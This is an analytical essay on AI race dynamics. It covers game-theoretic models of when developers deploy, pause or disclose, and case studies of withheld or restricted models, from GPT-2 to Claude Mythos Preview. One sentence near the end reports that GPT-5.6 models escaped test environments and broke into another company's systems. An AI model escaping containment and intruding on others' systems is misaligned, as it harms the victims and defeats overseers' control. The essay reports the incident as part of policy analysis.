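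A cap on computing power that outsiders could check would be more believable than a statement of intent. But a permanent cap would leave the developer unable to respond if its rivals raced.

### Deploying too soon, or letting others go first

Choi and colleagues model two developers that already have systems and must decide when to deploy them. Each can deploy now, or test for one period and then decide. A safe system earns a profit in every period it is on the market. An unsafe system causes a catastrophe, after which its developer pays for part of the damage and withdraws the system.

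Suppose each system has a 55% chance of being unsafe. A safe system earns 1 per period if it has the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs its developer 1, or half as much if both developers deploy and share the market. Testing always finds the danger, and a developer that deploys first keeps 80% of the market if its rival follows. The paper's formulas then give these expected payoffs:

| Outcome for the developer | The two systems' risks are independent | Both are safe or both are unsafe |
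|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| It deploys alone | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| It waits while its rival deploys | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Both deploy | 0.30 | 0.18 |

If the risks of the developers' systems are independent, the choice between deploying and waiting is an assurance game. Each developer prefers to wait if its rival waits, but deploys if its rival deploys, because of what Choi and colleagues call fear of missing out. If the systems share the same flaws, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A developer with a safe system then always faces a rival with a safe system, so the larger market share from deploying first is worth more. An entrant that builds its models much like everyone else's may therefore put more pressure on rivals to deploy than one that tries a different approach.

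Competition can also make developers wait longer than is good for them. Suppose the systems share the same flaws, the chance that they are unsafe is 63%, testing catches the danger 70% of the time, and the first mover keeps 60% of the market. A developer that deploys alone expects to lose 0.04, while a rival that waits to see the result expects to gain 0.15. Each gets 0.02 if both wait and 0.06 if both deploy. Each does better by waiting whatever its rival does, and does best when the rival deploys first, although both would be better off if both deployed than if both waited.

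A late entrant may look cautious when it is only waiting to learn from others' accidents. Rivals who see it wait learn little about what it will do once the danger is clearer.

Choi and colleagues call this outcome insufficient entry because the developers' joint profits would be higher if they deployed sooner. But society is best off if neither developer deploys before testing, provided that a catastrophe would be harmful enough and the second period doesn't matter much more than the first. The model also leaves out the shared hazard. In the model, an unsafe system harms the public and its own developer, but it does not destroy the rival's business, and withdrawing it ends the danger.

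### One more developer

Gan calculates how the number of developers affects a race. The table shows the results when all of them race and the technology stays the same.

| Developers | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| 4 | 95% | 15 | 81% |

With two developers, each accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 5.0 percentage points. With three, the figure is 8.3 points, and with four it is 10.6. Each newcomer is another rival from whom a fast developer can win the prize. It also reduces the share of the total danger that each developer counts as its own. (More teams also meant more danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model.)

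The second effect depends on Gan's debatable assumption that the industry's total hazard at a given speed is the same however many developers there are. A third developer therefore cuts each one's share from a half to a third. If each developer instead adds a fixed amount of danger, the required reduction under Gan's formula is 7.5 points with two developers, 8.3 with three and 8.0 with four, so a fourth developer would make the others race slightly less hard. Total risk still rises with each entrant in Gan's calculations, which cover up to five developers, because a disaster can start in more places.

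This second version also shows how a restrained newcomer would affect a race between two others. If the two race alone, Gan's formulas imply that each spends about 35% of its computing power on capability research, with about a 56% chance of catastrophe. Those figures barely change if a third developer joins and does almost no capability research, but the risk rises to 75% if it races too. In this model, nearly all the harm from a cautious developer's entry would come if it later abandoned its restraint, so it matters a great deal whether it can stay cautious once it has investors and customers.

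### Announcing and publishing

Developers can compete over announcements as well as releases. Qi considers a rule that makes developers wait between announcing a finished model and releasing it, and assumes that they can't improve the model in the meantime. Qi concludes that they would announce earlier to make up for the wait. With a wait of 0.19 time units, they would announce at time 0.19 instead of 0.38. The release date would not change, but the model's quality would fall from 0.32 to 0.17.

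Qi calls this the paper's most striking result, but it does not follow from the payoffs in the paper. The wait is the same for both developers, so it lowers the values of leading and following in the same proportion, and the two are still equal at 0.38. Developers would therefore announce the same model on the date they would otherwise have released it, and the public would get it later.

A wait could still have the effect Qi describes if a developer had to meet a fixed date, such as the launch of a foreign rival exempt from the rule, because the developer would then have to freeze its model sooner. Even on Qi's account, the problem disappears if developers may keep improving their models during the wait.

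Publishing findings can be a competitive move too. Baker and Mezzetti's *Disclosure as a Strategy in the Patent Race* (2005) explains why a firm might publish research it could have kept secret. An invention earns a patent only if it goes far enough beyond what is already public, so publishing a result raises the standard later inventions must meet.

Suppose an invention has to be five steps beyond public knowledge. The leader has taken four steps and the laggard two. If the laggard publishes its two steps, the finish line moves from five to seven. The leader now needs three more steps instead of one, and the laggard needs five instead of three. The laggard is no closer to the leader, but it has more time to catch up.

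A laggard in a patent race can delay the leader by publishing its methods, because the patent office then requires a larger advance over what is already known. AI developers don't need a patent to release a model, so publishing can't delay the leader in this way, but it can reduce what the leader gains by being first. Choi and colleagues recommend public support for open models, which anyone can download, partly for this reason. Qi warns that a leader that expects a slower rival to give a model away may hurry to make money before the free model arrives.

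Both could be right. A free model that is already available lowers the reward for being first, whereas one that is expected soon gives the leader a deadline. If so, staged disclosure would have a drawback, because announcing an open model in advance would put more pressure on the leader than publishing it with little notice.

Choi and colleagues cite Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti, who found that disclosing private information can reduce or worsen wasteful haste when firms race to invest in a risky project.

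### The case for a cautious entrant

If newcomers tend to make a race more dangerous, a developer worried about the danger needs a good reason to join. Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI to start the company, have given three reasons for doing so.

In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic argued that some dangers may appear only in very capable systems, and that some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers therefore need frontier systems to study them. The company also acknowledged that work motivated by safety could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology.

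The second is influence over norms. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a good practice and its competitors come under pressure to copy it. The third is influence over policy, since governments listen to the companies that build the most advanced systems and can learn from them which precautions are practical.

The evidence on norms is mixed. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied safety measures to the capabilities of its models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable policies within about eight months. But the British government was also asking companies to publish safety policies before its AI summit that November, so it is hard to know how much Anthropic's example contributed. Rivals that copy a safety policy may still keep developing AI just as fast.

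All three reasons apply only to a developer at or near the frontier, so they support being a careful competitor but hardly a small one. Anthropic may have gained its influence by becoming large enough to threaten the incumbents, which an entrant should avoid according to judo economics.

Safe Superintelligence tried to avoid this problem by selling nothing. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded the company with two partners in June 2024. They said that its first product would be a safe superintelligence, and that releasing nothing before then would protect it from commercial pressure.

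A company without products takes no customers from its rivals, but it still competes with them for researchers, chips and investment. It also has no releases from which rivals can judge its progress. If they fear that a superintelligence could appear without warning, they may race harder than they would against a company whose progress they can follow.

Sutskever later became less attached to the plan. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he still saw an advantage in staying out of the market's daily competition. But he said the company might change course if superintelligence took a long time to build, and that there was value in letting people see powerful AI in use. He also put more weight than before on releasing AI gradually, and thought that even a company aiming straight for superintelligence would have to release it in steps. He mainly wanted to prepare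 society, but a gradual release would also let rivals follow the company's progress.

The history of these companies supports the objection that every cautious entrant adds pressure. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly as a counterweight to Google. Anthropic's founders were dissatisfied with how OpenAI handled safety, and Sutskever left OpenAI before he started Safe Superintelligence. Each group could reasonably believe that the race would continue without it, but together they added three competitors.

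Entrants can also change under the pressure of the race. Choi and colleagues quote the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma, who resigned from Anthropic in February 2026 and wrote that people there constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most.

A defender of Anthropic could fairly reply that its founders would otherwise have worked for another developer, so their departure moved talent around without adding to it. The same argument is less convincing for money, since Anthropic attracted billions of dollars from Amazon and Google, and it seems unlikely that all of it would have gone into frontier models anyway.

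### Pausing from behind

A developer that has entered the race and fallen behind may have a selfish reason to stop. If it is certain to lose, it is better off losing to a leader that has time to be careful than to one that hurries, and pausing in public may give the leader that time.

Suppose the laggard values its own safe victory at 1, a safe victory by the leader at 0.2, and a disaster at 0. If both race, there is a 50% chance of disaster and the laggard can't win, so its expected value is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. If the laggard pauses and the leader responds by slowing down, the chance of disaster falls to 30% and the laggard's expected value rises to 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. If the leader ignores the pause, the laggard's expected value is still 0.10. The laggard therefore loses nothing by pausing, even if it thinks the leader probably won't respond.

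If the laggard stops, the leader can safely slow down as long as it would notice the laggard starting again and could then stay ahead. The leader would win either way, and slowing down makes a safe victory more likely.

A small chance of winning weakens the argument considerably. Suppose the laggard would have a 5% chance of overtaking the leader if it kept racing. Racing is then worth 0.5 × (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.12, so the laggard should pause only if it thinks the leader is at least 50% likely to slow down. A laggard that thinks the leader's victory would be as bad as a disaster has no reason to pause.

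A developer that keeps racing and comes second must also gain little more than one that stops. This may be true if the first superintelligence gives its owner control of everything. But in an ordinary market, a company can make a lot of money from the second-best model, and it would give that up by pausing.

If several developers are behind, the leader will set its pace by the closest of them, so a pause by a distant one changes little. A pause by the developer in second place would help most, but of those behind, that developer has the best chance of winning and therefore the most to lose by stopping.

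## Holding a model back quietly

A developer can also finish a model, keep it off the market and say nothing about it. Anthropic did this with the first version of Claude in 2022. OpenAI did it with GPT-4 over much of the same period, and asked forecasters whether a longer wait would make the race less intense.

### Claude before ChatGPT

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) dates the training of the first Claude to the spring of 2022, though Cliffipedia, a copy of Wikipedia, dates it to the summer. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Anthropic*, selected partners were using Claude in late 2022 and a wider group of testers in early 2023. The delay of "roughly six months" that Amodei remembers therefore seems to have ended when the partners got access, which was before the public did.

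In March 2023, Anthropic said it had decided to use Claude for safety research instead of releasing it, and that it wanted to be careful about demonstrating frontier capabilities. It said it had since begun releasing Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

Amodei later gave fuller reasons. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, in early 2025, he said the company had doubts about safety and was also unsure that it wanted to be the one to start a race. A year later he emphasized the race. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) quotes him saying on a podcast that Anthropic feared an "arms race" that would leave too little time to build the systems safely. These reasons are compatible, but he gave them all after ChatGPT had shown everybody what a chatbot could set off.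 A document from the summer of 2022 would be better evidence of what the company was thinking then.

Amodei calls the decision "very commercially expensive" and says it lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. Fortune also says Claude has less brand recognition than ChatGPT. No one knows how much of that gap an earlier release would have prevented, because Claude might have found a much smaller audience than ChatGPT, which anyone could use for free.

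CSET treated the delay as a costly signal. It argued that by waiting until another company had released a similar product, Anthropic showed it was willing to avoid the frantic corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to cause.

But the delay was secret, and neither OpenAI nor Google slowed down in 2022. By the time Anthropic described the delay in March 2023, it was already releasing Claude. Rivals could learn something about Anthropic's character, but they no longer had any restraint to match. OpenAI launched GPT-4 six days after Anthropic described the delay, on a schedule it had presumably set well before.

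Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly objected to the CSET paper's favorable comparison of Anthropic with his own company, which is hardly the reaction that signaling is meant to produce in a rival. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, sat on OpenAI's board.

The delay may also be weaker evidence of Anthropic's intentions than the eventual loss suggests, because the strength of that evidence depends on what the company expected to lose at the time. ChatGPT's success surprised the people who built it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that "None of us were that enamored by it" (quoted in Willison, 2025). If a developer thinks its chatbot has a 5% chance of being worth 100 and a 95% chance of being worth nothing, it gives up an expected value of 5 by shelving it, even if a rival's chatbot later turns out to be worth 100. Anthropic may have expected to lose more than that, but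 nobody outside the company knows.

News of Claude may also have leaked from Anthropic. One forum commenter claimed that OpenAI employees had heard about Claude's abilities, and put the chance at about 30% that OpenAI developed ChatGPT largely because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration. The claim is hearsay and the 30% is a guess, but they point to a weakness of quiet delays. A rival that hears about an impressive model through a leak probably won't learn that the developer plans to hold it back. The rival may then expect a competing release, which in the preemption models of the previous section leads it to bring its own release forward.

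A better argument for the delay is that, if releasing Claude would have started the race, holding it back postponed the start until somebody else released something similar. This argument doesn't depend on signaling, because rivals didn't have to see the restraint or believe in it. Amodei claims roughly this much when he says "probably the world gained a few months."

Holding a model back can't gain a developer more time than the next developer needs to get ready, which in this case was six to eight months after Claude's training. It also works only once. Amodei called the unreleased Claude a "one-time overhang", meaning capability that the public had not yet seen. After ChatGPT came out, Anthropic could no longer delay the start of the race, and he describes the company concluding that it might as well release its own model.

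Quietly delaying releases as a regular practice could even make cooperation harder. When a company trains new models at full speed but releases them late, the detection lag grows, which makes cheating more tempting in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing game.

### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT modestly. In the announcement that Willison reproduces, Altman called it "an early demo" and "very much a research release". OpenAI's customers were already using the model behind it, GPT-3.5. The main change was that anyone could now talk to it for free in a web browser.

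Google reacted as if to a major advance. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, tried to speed up product approvals. The company created a fast-track review, the "Green Lane", to push the employees who check AI products for fairness and ethics to approve them sooner. It also said in an internal presentation that it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take.

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's launch, as KubeDojo's *Chapter 59* recounts. Only trusted testers could use it until Google opened it to the public in March. Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, unveiled an AI-powered version of its Bing search engine the day after Google's announcement. The AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety* quotes the institute's managing director, Sarah Myers West, calling the competition "a race to the bottom". She worried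 that products were appearing before anyone fully understood how they behaved.

Google could move this fast because it already had LaMDA, the language model on which it built Bard, and had kept it from the general public. So at least three companies had capable chatbots in 2022 and were holding them back to some degree. When one of them stopped holding back, the others followed within months. Players in an assurance game behave this way once they see a rival race, but Google's behavior would look much the same in a prisoner's dilemma if it had underestimated the prize until it saw ChatGPT.

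OpenAI could choose how to describe ChatGPT but couldn't control how many people used it, and Google was responding to its popularity. CSET notes that not all signals are intentional. Publicity may still matter, since a boastful launch might have alarmed Google even more. But a developer shouldn't expect modest language to keep rivals calm about a product that millions of people want.

### The GPT-4 forecasts

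When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it was holding back a much stronger model. It had been preparing GPT-4 for release since early August 2022.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published with the model in March 2023, introduces the term "acceleration risk". OpenAI was worried that racing would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and shorten AI timelines, each of which would make AI more dangerous for society. It gives this as one reason for spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the launch. (Another copy of the card says eight months.)

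To find out how the launch might affect the race, OpenAI recruited expert forecasters, judging their expertise by their past scores in forecasting competitions rather than their knowledge of AI. The forecasters predicted how changes to the launch date, publicity and method of selling access would affect concrete indicators of acceleration risk.

The forecasters expected several changes to reduce acceleration. The card names two of them:

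- delaying GPT-4 by a further six months
- publicizing it more quietly than OpenAI had publicized GPT-3

OpenAI calls its approach "still experimental" and says it is working on more reliable estimates. It also warns, based on recent deployments, that quiet publicity may have little effect, particularly when a launch gives people easy access to new capabilities. It doesn't name the deployments, but ChatGPT fits the description well.

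The card leaves out most of what a reader would need to weigh the forecasts, including the number of forecasters, the indicators, the probabilities and the size of the expected effects. A delay would count as reducing acceleration whether it lowered the chance of a hurried rival launch from 80% to 40% or only to 78%. The larger drop would be a strong reason to wait, but the smaller one probably wouldn't be.

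OpenAI also had to pick one launch, so nobody can check how the others would have turned out. Forecasting competitions reward people for predictions that can be checked later. Someone can be very good at these competitions and still be poor at judging what a rival would have done if OpenAI had waited until September.

The card doesn't explain why the forecasters expected a delay to help. Rivals may have been expected to relax on seeing OpenAI's caution, but they might also have had less to catch up with and fewer customers asking them for something as good as GPT-4. In that case the delay, as with Claude, would postpone the event that prompts rivals to speed up, and it would work best if they didn't know about the unreleased model.

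OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, without waiting the further six months, and described the launch as a balance between limiting risk, enabling good uses and learning from what happened. It publicized the launch by publishing the model's scores on professional exams and streaming a live demonstration. Microsoft confirmed the same day that its new Bing had been running on GPT-4, so some members of the public had been using the model for up to five weeks before the system card appeared.

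In hindsight, OpenAI could probably have waited without losing its lead, since Anthropic's Claude 2, released in July 2023, was still clearly weaker than GPT-4. But OpenAI would have lost half a year of sales, and it couldn't have been sure in March how close its rivals were.

OpenAI also studied GPT-4's effect on international stability and concluded that it would come mainly from increased demand for competing products abroad. It listed other factors that could speed up the race, including government innovation policies, informal alliances between states and know-how shared between scientists. A quieter announcement would do little to change these factors.

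CSET considered how well the system card, itself a kind of disclosure, worked as a signal. Researchers who wanted to understand GPT-4's risks received it well. It was less successful as evidence of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because ChatGPT had already set off the rush that OpenAI said it wanted to avoid. Rivals had spent the winter catching up with ChatGPT, so they had little reason to treat a chapter on acceleration risk as an invitation to slow down.

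### Did Anthropic promise to stay behind?

If Anthropic had a policy of never releasing a model better than its rivals' models, the 2022 delay would be part of a pattern that rivals could rely on. Many people in the AI safety community thought it had such a policy, and they were angry in March 2024 when Anthropic released Claude 3 and presented the largest version, Opus, as an advance on the frontier.

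The public record is thin. In March 2023, Anthropic wrote that it generally didn't publish research on capabilities "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". In context, this was an explanation of why the company kept certain research private and didn't address which models it would sell, though critics have quoted it as a promise. In the same document, Anthropic warned that too much caution could leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on systems far behind the frontier. It also planned to make "externally legible commitments" about dangerous capabilities in the near future, which suggests it didn't think it had made them yet. It published its scaling policy that September.

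The claim that Anthropic made a promise therefore rests mostly on people's memories of private conversations. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, recalled a long talk with Amodei in late October 2022. He came away thinking that Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would offer customers only its second-best models and wait for somebody else to move first. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, had the same impression. One critic gives a second-hand account that Nishad Singh, a former executive at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and another early investor, did too.

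Anthropic employees describe it differently. When another forum writer asked several of them about it at a social event, some replied that it had never been an explicit commitment and might have been the company's working priority at the time. Others reportedly agreed that the company had implied something of the kind.

These people are unlikely to have all misheard. Amodei probably described holding back as the plan, and some listeners took the plan for a promise. But nobody has produced a recording or a written commitment, and the recollections became public only after Claude 3 had made them controversial. This evidence doesn't show whether he was careless, changed his mind or meant to leave a reassuring impression.

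One defender of Anthropic argued that the AI safety community tends to mistake statements of current intention for firm promises, and that the complaint relied on one offhand line and a few impressions. Critics replied that the misunderstanding had lasted for years and had helped Anthropic attract staff and money. They said Anthropic should have corrected it if it was a misunderstanding, and should have announced the change if its policy had changed. They seem right that a change should be announced, even if Anthropic never made a promise, because rivals who plan around a developer's restraint need to know when it ends.

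Anthropic's behavior can't settle the matter either. Claude 1 and Claude 2 were weaker than the best public models, as the supposed policy required, but they would also have been weaker if Anthropic had been racing as hard as it could and was behind. An outsider could have distinguished the two cases only by knowing what Anthropic had not released, which a quiet policy keeps hidden.

Anthropic's 2023 pitch to investors, with its talk of an uncatchable lead, looks like evidence against any such policy. But Branwen argued that a company can be uncatchable without selling its best model, because challengers know it could cut prices or release improvements it had held back as soon as they became a threat. Another commenter doubted that a start-up would ask for billions of dollars while promising never to outdo its main competitor. If Branwen is right, quietly holding better models in reserve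 would deter new entrants more than it would reassure existing rivals.

Even a sincere policy of this kind would have restrained only part of the race. As Branwen remembers it, Anthropic meant to keep investing heavily in larger models, so the policy would have delayed its releases without slowing its development work. The policy also depended on another developer releasing first. If every developer adopted it, no one would release anything until one of them gave in, and if only Anthropic adopted it, OpenAI would set the pace.

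One participant in the dispute proposed a compromise between a permanent promise and a vague intention. A developer would state its current policy and promise only to announce any change. That promise would be easier to keep than a permanent one, and rivals would learn that the restraint had ended without having to infer it from a product launch.

Anthropic would find the policy Branwen describes much harder to follow today. Fortune calls the company one of the leading rivals to OpenAI and Google, and a developer in the lead can wait for someone else to go first only by letting a rival catch up. In April 2026, Anthropic again had a model it thought too dangerous to release widely, Claude Mythos Preview. This time, as *The Deferral Trap* recounts, it announced the model and gave selected partners access.

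## Announcing a model while restricting access to it

A developer that announces a model but restricts access to it can warn people, which it can't do by quietly delaying the release. Software makers can start looking for flaws before attackers have the same tool, and governments can prepare. But rivals also learn from the announcement that such a model is possible.

Suppose a project would cost a rival 10 and earn it 20 if it worked. If the rival thinks there is a 40% chance of success, it expects to earn 8 and doesn't start. If another developer's announcement raises its estimate to 80%, it expects to earn 16 and goes ahead, even without access to that developer's model.

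OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019 but restricted access because it was worried about fake text. Anthropic did the same with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 because it was worried about hacking.

### GPT-2 in four stages

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write a page or more of coherent text but sometimes made errors, such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was withholding the full model because people might use it to write fake news, impersonate others or automate spam and abuse. It published a technical paper and the smallest version, then released the larger versions over the next nine months.

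| Month in 2019 | Size released (parameters) | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

(A model's parameters are its weights. OpenAI first gave the two smallest sizes as 117 and 345 million.)

The scores come from a survey by researchers at Cornell University, one of four institutions that studied the unreleased versions for OpenAI. Staging can help a developer decide whether to release a model, as it did here. The full model scored only 0.19 points higher for credibility than the next-largest version, and OpenAI said this made it more inclined to release the full model.

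OpenAI acknowledged in February that some researchers could already reproduce GPT-2. It said it hoped to limit how many did so and to give people time to discuss the implications. By August, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model.

Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish his version of GPT-2 but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Two master's students at Brown University did publish theirs, before OpenAI released the full model. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimated the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing and said the two students had never worked on language models before. The students adapted code from Grover, a similar model whose developers had kept back the largest versions, and used a text encoder that OpenAI had released with the small versions of GPT-2. These partial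 releases made the full model easier to replicate.

Cohen argued that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, MIT Technology Review reported. Large language models were then the best tools for detecting text written by other models. The digital rights group EFF criticized OpenAI for hinting at dangers without giving evidence for them.

In OpenAI's own assessment that November, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) found minimal evidence of misuse. This doesn't show that the delay worked, because we would also expect little misuse if GPT-2 had never been very dangerous. The researchers did find people on public forums discussing how to misuse the model, but thought that media coverage of the launch had prompted the discussions and that the people involved lacked the skill to do much.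 They also concluded that secrecy could no longer protect anyone, since OpenAI had already described the model and released smaller versions.

### What other developers copied

Several developers copied OpenAI's staged release. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released their model, Grover, in stages. The start-ups Hugging Face and AI21 Labs held back larger models: Hugging Face decided not to release the largest version of a chatbot based on GPT-2, and AI21 Labs released only a small version of its text generator. OpenAI says the Grover team and Hugging Face explicitly adopted an approach like its own.

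But nobody seems to have slowed down. By August 2019, Nvidia had trained a version of GPT-2 with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as the original. Other developers had released models larger than GPT-2 by the time OpenAI finished its staged release in November. The developers who copied OpenAI's caution are encouraging evidence about norms, but they gave up few sales by holding models back, because text generators earned little money that year.

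OpenAI and other developers communicated poorly with each other. Before announcing GPT-2, OpenAI didn't know whether other developers would soon publish something similar, and it was later largely unable to find out how far replication efforts had got. The Brown team tried several times to reach OpenAI's GPT-2 team with technical questions but never succeeded.

Another problem is that the developer chooses who gets early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warns that outside auditors may fear losing their access if they publish unflattering results, and proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose the auditors instead. No such board existed five years later, when Anthropic had to decide who would get early access to its model.

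### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic may not have been able to keep Mythos Preview secret. News of the model leaked in March 2026, according to LLMBase's *Anthropic Claude Mythos Preview Powers Project Glasswing Cybersecurity Consortium* (2026), citing Wired. On April 7, Anthropic announced the model and published its system card. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that this was the first system card Anthropic had published for a model it wasn't selling.

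The model could find and exploit flaws in software with little human help. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) predicts that such abilities will soon spread, perhaps to people who would use them recklessly. The company therefore gave early access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so they could fix their own software and open-source software first. More than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

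Anthropic restricted who could use Mythos Preview but did not say it would develop AI more slowly. It called the model's abilities another reason why the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". A Chinese developer would be very unlikely to read this as an invitation to slow down.

The announcement also gave rivals a hint about how to build a similar model. Mosk (2026) reports in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* that Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for hacking. The ability came from better reasoning about code and greater autonomy, which every major developer was already pursuing for commercial reasons. Rivals could therefore expect to develop the same ability by continuing their current work.

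### The charge of marketing

Some people suspected a sales pitch. An article carried by TPI Media Group in April pointed out that awe at Anthropic's technology was good for business and would make the company more attractive to investors if it went public, which it later filed to do.

Outsiders confirmed much of what Anthropic said about Mythos Preview. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that it solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could solve a year earlier. It was also the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, although nobody was defending the network. Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser.

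Anthropic also published cryptographic hashes for many of the flaws it couldn't yet describe safely. Each hash is a short code computed from the details of a flaw. Once the software makers have fixed the flaw and Anthropic reveals the details, anyone can check that they match the hash, so the company can't invent its discoveries afterwards.

This evidence shows that the danger was real, but it doesn't show why Anthropic held the model back. A restricted release can be both prudent and profitable. Once the free credits ran out, Anthropic planned to charge participants $25 per million input tokens (small pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. The credits also cost Anthropic less than $100 million to provide, because it calculated that figure from its own prices. As with any publicized delay, the more of its lost sales Anthropic recovered, the weaker the restriction was as evidence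 of its intentions.

### Whether defenders benefit

Defenders can gain from a restricted release whether or not rivals slow down. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a developer that decides when defenders and attackers get a new AI model. Attackers then race to exploit each flaw before defenders can patch it, and defenders have more steps to complete because they must test and distribute the patch.

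Suppose, for example, that an attacker needs two steps to prepare an attack, while a defender needs three steps to prepare a patch and another week to ship it. Each step takes four weeks with the old model and two weeks with the new one.

| Who has the new model | Attack ready after | Patch shipped after |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 8 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Everyone | 4 weeks | 7 weeks |
| Defenders only | 8 weeks | 7 weeks |

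Defenders can patch a vulnerability before attackers exploit it only if defenders alone have the new model. Landolt and colleagues conclude that defenders benefit from being more capable than attackers, and that raising both sides' capabilities can leave defenders worse off. Defenders lose this advantage as soon as any developer gives attackers an equally capable model, so each developer's restriction is more effective if its rivals restrict their models too.

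Mosk compared firms that had access to Mythos Preview with Chinese and Russian technology firms, which Anthropic's terms excluded. The firms with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed and took no longer to fix them. They also disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact ones.

The effect on attacks is less clear. The share of these firms' vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%, but Mosk finds that the number exploited did not change. Doubling the number of disclosures would halve the share even if attackers exploited as many flaws as before. The study is good evidence that the extra disclosures didn't help attackers, but weaker evidence that they prevented attacks. Mosk also can't see whether users installed the patches.

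Some firms without access may have benefited indirectly. Independent researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, had no access to Mythos Preview and now had to compete with it. A researcher who had worked only on the partners' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software.

The restriction may also have given excluded countries a reason to develop AI faster. Chinese firms could not use Mythos Preview to protect their own software, so they had to rely on weaker models. A government in that position could reasonably conclude that it needs its own frontier model for defense.

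### How rivals responded

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, too soon for GPT-5.5 to have been a response. AISI counts the two models' gains in hacking ability among the largest it has seen, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported in May that both had exceeded AISI's forecasts. On ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and Mythos Preview 57.2. OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public with limits on risky cyber uses and offered a less limited version to vetted security professionals.

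Over the following months OpenAI's practice came to look much more like Anthropic's:

- On June 26, it restricted a new model at the request of the Trump administration, as described in AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).
- In August, it divided its security program, Daybreak, into Blue and Red tiers and offered a new model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, only to approved users, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.
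- On September 1, it said it would release GPT-6 Astra broadly but let only a small group of testers use its full hacking abilities, as Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, reported.
- On November 5, it gave a few approved customers a still stronger model, GPT-6 Cyber. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, gives the reason as concern that it could supercharge cyberattacks in the wrong hands.

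OpenAI may have copied Anthropic, but it also had its own reasons, any of which could explain its decisions even if Mythos Preview had never existed. OpenAI had assessed Astra as reaching the "Critical" level of cyber risk. Its GPT-5.6 models had escaped from test environments that summer and broken into another company's systems. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber partly on a simulation of that incident. The government had also asked in June for a restriction.

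There is little sign that Anthropic's example slowed OpenAI's development. OpenAI released four models with advanced hacking abilities between April and November. It paused some training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but only after problems with its own models.

Google was a Glasswing partner, so it could see Mythos Preview's capabilities firsthand. It announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30 and restricted access at first, as Business Today reported in *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). The model list in *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) dates Argon to October 13, which may be when Google widened access. If so, the restriction lasted about two weeks and could have been part of an ordinary phased launch, which makes Argon weak evidence that Google copied anyone.

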